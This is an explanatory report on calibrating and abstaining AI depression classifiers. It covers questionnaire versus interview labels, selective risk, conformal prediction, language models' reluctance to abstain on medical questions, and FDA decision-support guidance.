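If a classifier's labels are questionnaire results, recalibrating it with more questionnaires will not make its output the probability of a diagnosis. A calibration plot based on those questionnaires will not show how that probability differs from the classifier's output.

Suppose an interview revealed with certainty who has major depression but nothing else about how people will fill in the PHQ-8. Given the questionnaire's accuracy, the calibrated probability of a positive PHQ-8 result would be 86% for people with major depression and 14% for everyone else. A clinic that referred anyone with a probability above 10% would refer everyone, including people who certainly do not have major depression.

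The size and even the direction of the disagreement vary from place to place.

| Study | Positive on the questionnaire | Depressed according to the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, cutoff 10 | 22% | 9% |
| Pregnant women in Pakistan, PHQ-9 cutoff 10 | about 33% | 26% |
| Patients with chronic illnesses in South Africa, PHQ-9 cutoff 10 | about 8% | 11% |
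| German adults, PHQ-9 diagnostic rule | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The postnatal figures come from *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, the Pakistani ones from *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version*, and the German ones from *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*.

Raising the questionnaire's cutoff does not solve this. In the postnatal studies, a cutoff of 14 matched the interviews' prevalence almost exactly on average, but in individual studies the estimate was up to 17 percentage points too low or 18 too high. Even when the questionnaire and interview give similar prevalence, they may identify different people. In the German survey, the questionnaire identified only 38% of the people whom the interview classified as depressed.

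Diagnostic interviews also differ as reference standards. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* cites a pooled PHQ-9 sensitivity of 88% against semi-structured interviews but 67% to 75% against fully structured ones. Clinicians' judgements can differ too. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed on diagnoses after watching the same recorded interviews. A classifier calibrated to one group's diagnoses would have been miscalibrated for the other's, even for the same patients.

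Recorded diagnoses add another source of error, because doctors miss many cases. De Hond and colleagues note that depression affects up to 20% of patients with cancer, but only 2.7% of the patients they studied were diagnosed with it in the first month of treatment. The figures are not directly comparable, since the study excluded anyone diagnosed in the previous year. A model calibrated to such records estimates the chance that a doctor will record depression. It will understate depression most in the groups where doctors miss it most often, and checking the model against the same records would not show the error.

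## Can a classifier pass its uncertain cases to a clinician?

A classifier can pass its least confident cases to a clinician, and it will usually be more accurate on the rest. Guaranteeing a particular error rate is harder and takes more labelled cases than most interview studies have. When abstaining is left to the language model itself, it often answers when it should not.

### Coverage and selective risk

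Suppose a classifier labels 200 patients as depressed or not depressed, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is 95% for 80 patients, 85% for 60, 70% for 40 and 55% for 20. The clinic accepts a label only if the confidence reaches a cutoff, and a clinician assesses the other patients.

| Confidence cutoff | Automatic answers | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
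| None | 200 | 100% | 34 | 17% |
| 60% | 180 | 90% | 25 | 14% |
| 80% | 140 | 70% | 13 | 9% |
| 90% | 80 | 40% | 4 | 5% |

Coverage is the share of patients who get an automatic answer. Selective risk is the average loss among those patients, which here is the error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a more selective system can make fewer errors but answers fewer queries.

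This kind of abstention needs only a good ranking, in which wrong labels tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and reports confidence of 99%, 97%, 90% and 75% for the same four groups. The clinic can still choose any row of the table by accepting the 40%, 70% or 90% of labels with the highest confidence. But if the clinic wants at most 5% errors and so accepts every label with at least 95% confidence, it will accept 140 labels, and 9% of them will be wrong.

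Abstention is also difficult when many cases have the same score, because the clinic has to accept or reject all of them together. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a language model's own probabilities were bunched together, and almost no cases could be automated at 95% accuracy. With a calibrated score that combined several pieces of evidence, 42% of cases could be automated at that accuracy. The combined score must have ranked the cases differently, as well as being better calibrated.

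Studies of depression interviews have reported only parts of this trade-off. Wu and colleagues gave the accuracy above their confidence cutoff but not the coverage. R-GCRED has a reported abstention rate of 8.7%. Small samples are also a problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting selective risk when a system accepts fewer than 50 predictions, and the whole DAIC-WOZ test set has 47 people.

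### Which patients should a clinician see?

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces abstention to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a system should abstain rather than risk an error. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a review carries a penalty of c, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above c. With a review penalty of 0.1, it should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

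A single confidence cutoff suits screening poorly, because missed cases and needless referrals are not equally harmful. Suppose a missed case carries a penalty of 9, a needless referral 1, and a clinician's review of the interview 0.3, and that the review always settles the case correctly. For a patient with a probability p of being depressed, the expected penalty is 9p for clearing her and 1 − p for referring her. Review has the lowest expected penalty when p is between about 3% and 70%.

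If a patient has a 15% probability of depression, the classifier is 85% confident that she is not depressed, so a clinic with an 80% confidence cutoff would clear her without review. But with these costs, her probability is above the 10% referral threshold, and clearing her has the highest expected cost of the three choices. The clinic needs separate cutoffs for clearing and referring patients, and calibrated class probabilities to set them this way.

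### How many cases does a promise take?

A clinic that does not trust the probabilities can choose a cutoff by counting errors on labelled cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a method that works with any confidence score. For each candidate cutoff, the software counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest plausible true error rate. It then picks the cutoff that accepts the most cases while keeping the bound below the target error rate. If no cutoff qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

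The table shows how many accepted cases a clinic needs to be 95% sure, by the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound, that a single cutoff chosen in advance has an error rate of at most 5%.

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The DAIC-WOZ development set has 35 interviews, too few to support this guarantee. Even if a classifier labelled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 8%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that Dong and Shinnou also offer, would require 600 accepted cases without an error.

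A clinic that tries several cutoffs needs more accepted cases without an error, because one cutoff may look good by luck. With ten cutoffs, it needs 104 such cases. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of cutoffs, with a correction for trying several. Their printed algorithm omits the correction and tries every score in the calibration data as a cutoff, so the proof does not cover it.

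The guarantee also covers only the overall error rate. If a system classifies 100 people automatically and makes five errors, all five could be missed cases of depression. If ten of the 100 people were depressed, the system would have missed half of them.

### Conformal prediction in a two-class screen

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. In a depression screen, the set can contain "depressed", "not depressed", both or neither. The clinic can accept the label when the set contains only one and send the other patients to a clinician.

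Suppose the clinic wants the set to contain the true label 90% of the time and has 99 labelled patients whose data were not used to train the classifier.

1. For each of the 99, the software calculates a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A depressed patient with a predicted probability of 80% scores 0.20, and a patient who is not depressed but has the same prediction scores 0.80.
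2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose this score is 0.65.
3. For a new patient, it keeps every label whose own score would be at most 0.65, which means every label with a probability of at least 35%.

A new patient with an 80% probability of depression gets the set "depressed", because the 20% probability of "not depressed" is too low to include that label. A patient with a 55% probability gets both labels and goes to the clinician. If the score in the second step had been 0.30, a label would need a probability of at least 70%, so the patient at 55% would get an empty set and should still see a clinician.

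The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 patients, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that their scores are unrelated to the order in which they arrive or to which of them is new. The classifier does not have to be calibrated for the 90% guarantee to hold, but poor probabilities produce less useful sets.

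### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee averages over all patients, so it can hold even if the screen misses everyone with depression. Suppose 8% of patients are depressed and a classifier gives every patient an 8% probability of depression. With enough calibration cases, the 90% method would give every patient the single label "not depressed". The sets would contain the correct label for 92% of patients, which meets the guarantee, but for none of the patients with depression.

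Class-conditional conformal prediction avoids this by setting separate thresholds for depressed and non-depressed patients. In this example, everyone would get both labels, which is the right result because the classifier is no help. The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) cites a test on unbalanced text data in which separate thresholds made the sets only slightly less informative. But each class needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for a 90% guarantee and 19 for 95%. The DAIC-WOZ development set has 12 positive interviews, so a 95% guarantee for depressed patients would require putting "depressed" in every set.

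The average is also over possible calibration samples, as the formula in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* shows. For a clinic's particular sample of 99 calibration patients, the true coverage of the sets (the share that contain the right label) could easily be 85% or 94%. With about 500, the number used in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, the comparable range would be about 88% to 92%.

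A change in the patient population can break the coverage guarantee. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of people without depression and 78% of people with it. Overall coverage is about 90% at a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, but about 85% where 60% are, even if depressed people talk the same way in both places. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) also warns that treating several coughs from one person as independent can give misleading coverage, and the same applies to clips cut from one interview.

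### Many patients get both labels

A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors fall on the other patients. Fewer than 90% of the single labels may therefore be correct, even when the 90% guarantee holds.

In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), coverage (the share of prediction sets that contained the true outcome) was close to 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors fell among the 27.3% of patients who got a single prediction. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of those single predictions were wrong. The study recommends reporting the accuracy of single predictions and the abstention rate alongside coverage.

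The tuberculosis screen did better, with an AUC close to 0.8. At the 90% level, about a third of cases got both labels, which implies that roughly 15% of the single labels were wrong. At 95%, about half got both labels, and roughly 10% of the single labels were wrong. A depression classifier with a similar AUC might also have to pass a third to a half of its patients to a clinician.

### Depression scores, clinical text and self-harm

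Li and Zhou (2024), in *Conformal Depression Prediction*, used the method to estimate depression severity from videos of people's faces. Their system gives a range of scores instead of a set of labels, and one version adapts the width of the range to the person. A clinic could have the system abstain when the range includes scores on both sides of the PHQ-8 cutoff of 10. A range of 3 to 7 is entirely below the cutoff, but a range of 6 to 13 leaves the result open.

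In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) tested language models that extract medical facts from documents. The models were underconfident on drug labels, which have a regular structure, and overconfident on free-text radiology reports. With a separate threshold for each type of document, coverage was close to the target on both, and the system rejected 9% to 13% of the extractions. A threshold fitted to questionnaires or clinical notes may therefore be wrong for interviews.

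A system's formal guarantee can cover the wrong thing, as one self-harm screen shows. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly asked a language model whether a text was safe, unsafe or in need of escalation, and stopped when one answer was clearly the most frequent. If no answer was clearly ahead, the text went to a second prompted reviewer, then a third, and finally to a clinician.

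On 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, the main version of Karnam and Joshi's system sent only 3.7% to a clinician and wrongly passed 28% of the unsafe ones as safe. A single call to the model missed the same share. The system is guaranteed to probably find the model's most frequent answer or escalate, but that answer can be wrong every time. Karnam and Joshi attribute many of the misses to bad labels, including appropriate refusals marked as unsafe. They emphasise a 40% fall in the false-alarm rate, but the published rates correspond to four false alarms instead of seven, and the system needed 80 to 90 model calls per response.

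### When the model decides for itself

A clinic could also tell a language model to abstain when it is unsure. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with MedAbstain, a benchmark built from about 2,000 medical exam questions. They gave models each question with and without an option to abstain, and with and without its most important clue, which they used GPT-4.1-mini to remove.

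The table shows four models on one of the two question sets, answering without examples or written reasoning. The third column of figures is calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Abstention rate with the clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 55% | 1% | 56% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 8% | 49% | 11% |
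| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 14% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 37% | 54% | 45% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B became much more accurate on the questions it answered, and it did so by skipping more than a third of all the questions. Removing the clue from a question raised abstention rates by only 3 to 8 percentage points. Annotators checked Qwen models' answers to 49 questions with a missing clue and judged abstention appropriate for 38. The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less often in their built-in "thinking" mode.

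Machcha and colleagues also used conformal prediction, with a 90% target, and measured uncertainty by the number of answers in each set. Larger sets generally went with lower accuracy. They conclude that offering an option to abstain increases uncertainty more than removing a clue does. Part of that increase occurs because the extra option gives every set one more possible member. With reasoning, GPT-4o mini's average set grew by exactly one answer, from 5.71 to 6.71. But for GPT-4.1 without reasoning, removing the clue had the larger effect.

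The results tables list an abstention rate of zero for every GPT model, even on questions with no option to abstain, so those zeros may be a recording error. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and newer models may abstain more sensibly. However, GPT-5 also rarely chose "insufficient information" when Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answer.

Checking whether a model's answer is stable may work better than giving it an "I don't know" option. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, asked four small models general-knowledge and reasoning questions twice, adding that option the second time. The models seldom chose it but often switched to another answer. Treating every switch as an abstention reduced wrong answers from 40% of all questions to 20%, but it also discarded correct answers to about 9% of them. The error rate among the questions still answered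 was about 29%, so much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

### What happens after the case is passed on

Abstention improves care only if clinicians do better than the classifier on the patients it classifies with the least confidence. In the example with 200 patients, an 80% cutoff sends 60 people to a clinician, and the classifier's labels are wrong for 21 of them. If the clinician accepts all of those labels, the clinic makes the same 34 errors as it would without abstention. If she labels 48 of the 60 correctly, the total falls to 25.

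Seeing the model's confidence score might help a clinician reject wrong advice, or a high score might persuade her to accept it. Wu and colleagues, Karnam and Joshi, and Machcha and colleagues all evaluated models without a clinician making the final decision, so their results cannot settle this. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see no advice, a label alone, or a label with its confidence score, and would include cases where the label is known to be wrong. It would have to count how many correct labels clinicians rejected as well as how many wrong ones, since a clinician who distrusts every label would reject all the wrong ones.

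### What the FDA asks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some, but not all, decision-support software as medical devices. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the criteria Congress set for the exemption. According to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software must support a health professional and let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Those recommendations must not be intended as her primary basis for diagnosing or treating a patient.

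A tool that outputs only "82% likely depressed" would probably not qualify, because even a perfectly calibrated number gives a clinician no reasoning to check. Quoting the relevant parts of the interview would help. Automatic clearance is harder to exempt because no professional reviews the patients the software clears. According to CITI Program, software that analyses medical images, certain signals or patterns is likely to count as a device. That might include speech-based tools like SpeechT-RAG, which looks for patterns in recordings.

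The FDA's outside advisers discussed mental-health devices on November 6, 2025. Their main example was a prescription chatbot that treats depression, but they also considered a version that would diagnose and treat people without a professional's involvement. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted

- a full evaluation by a health professional before anyone prescribes the device
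- statistical analyses that consider false negatives and adverse events
- study participants who resemble real patients
- monitoring after release that follows trends over time.

They also said that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. For a screen that abstains, the equivalent trial would compare automatic clearance with clinician review of every patient. The committee's summary does not mention calibration or confidence scores.
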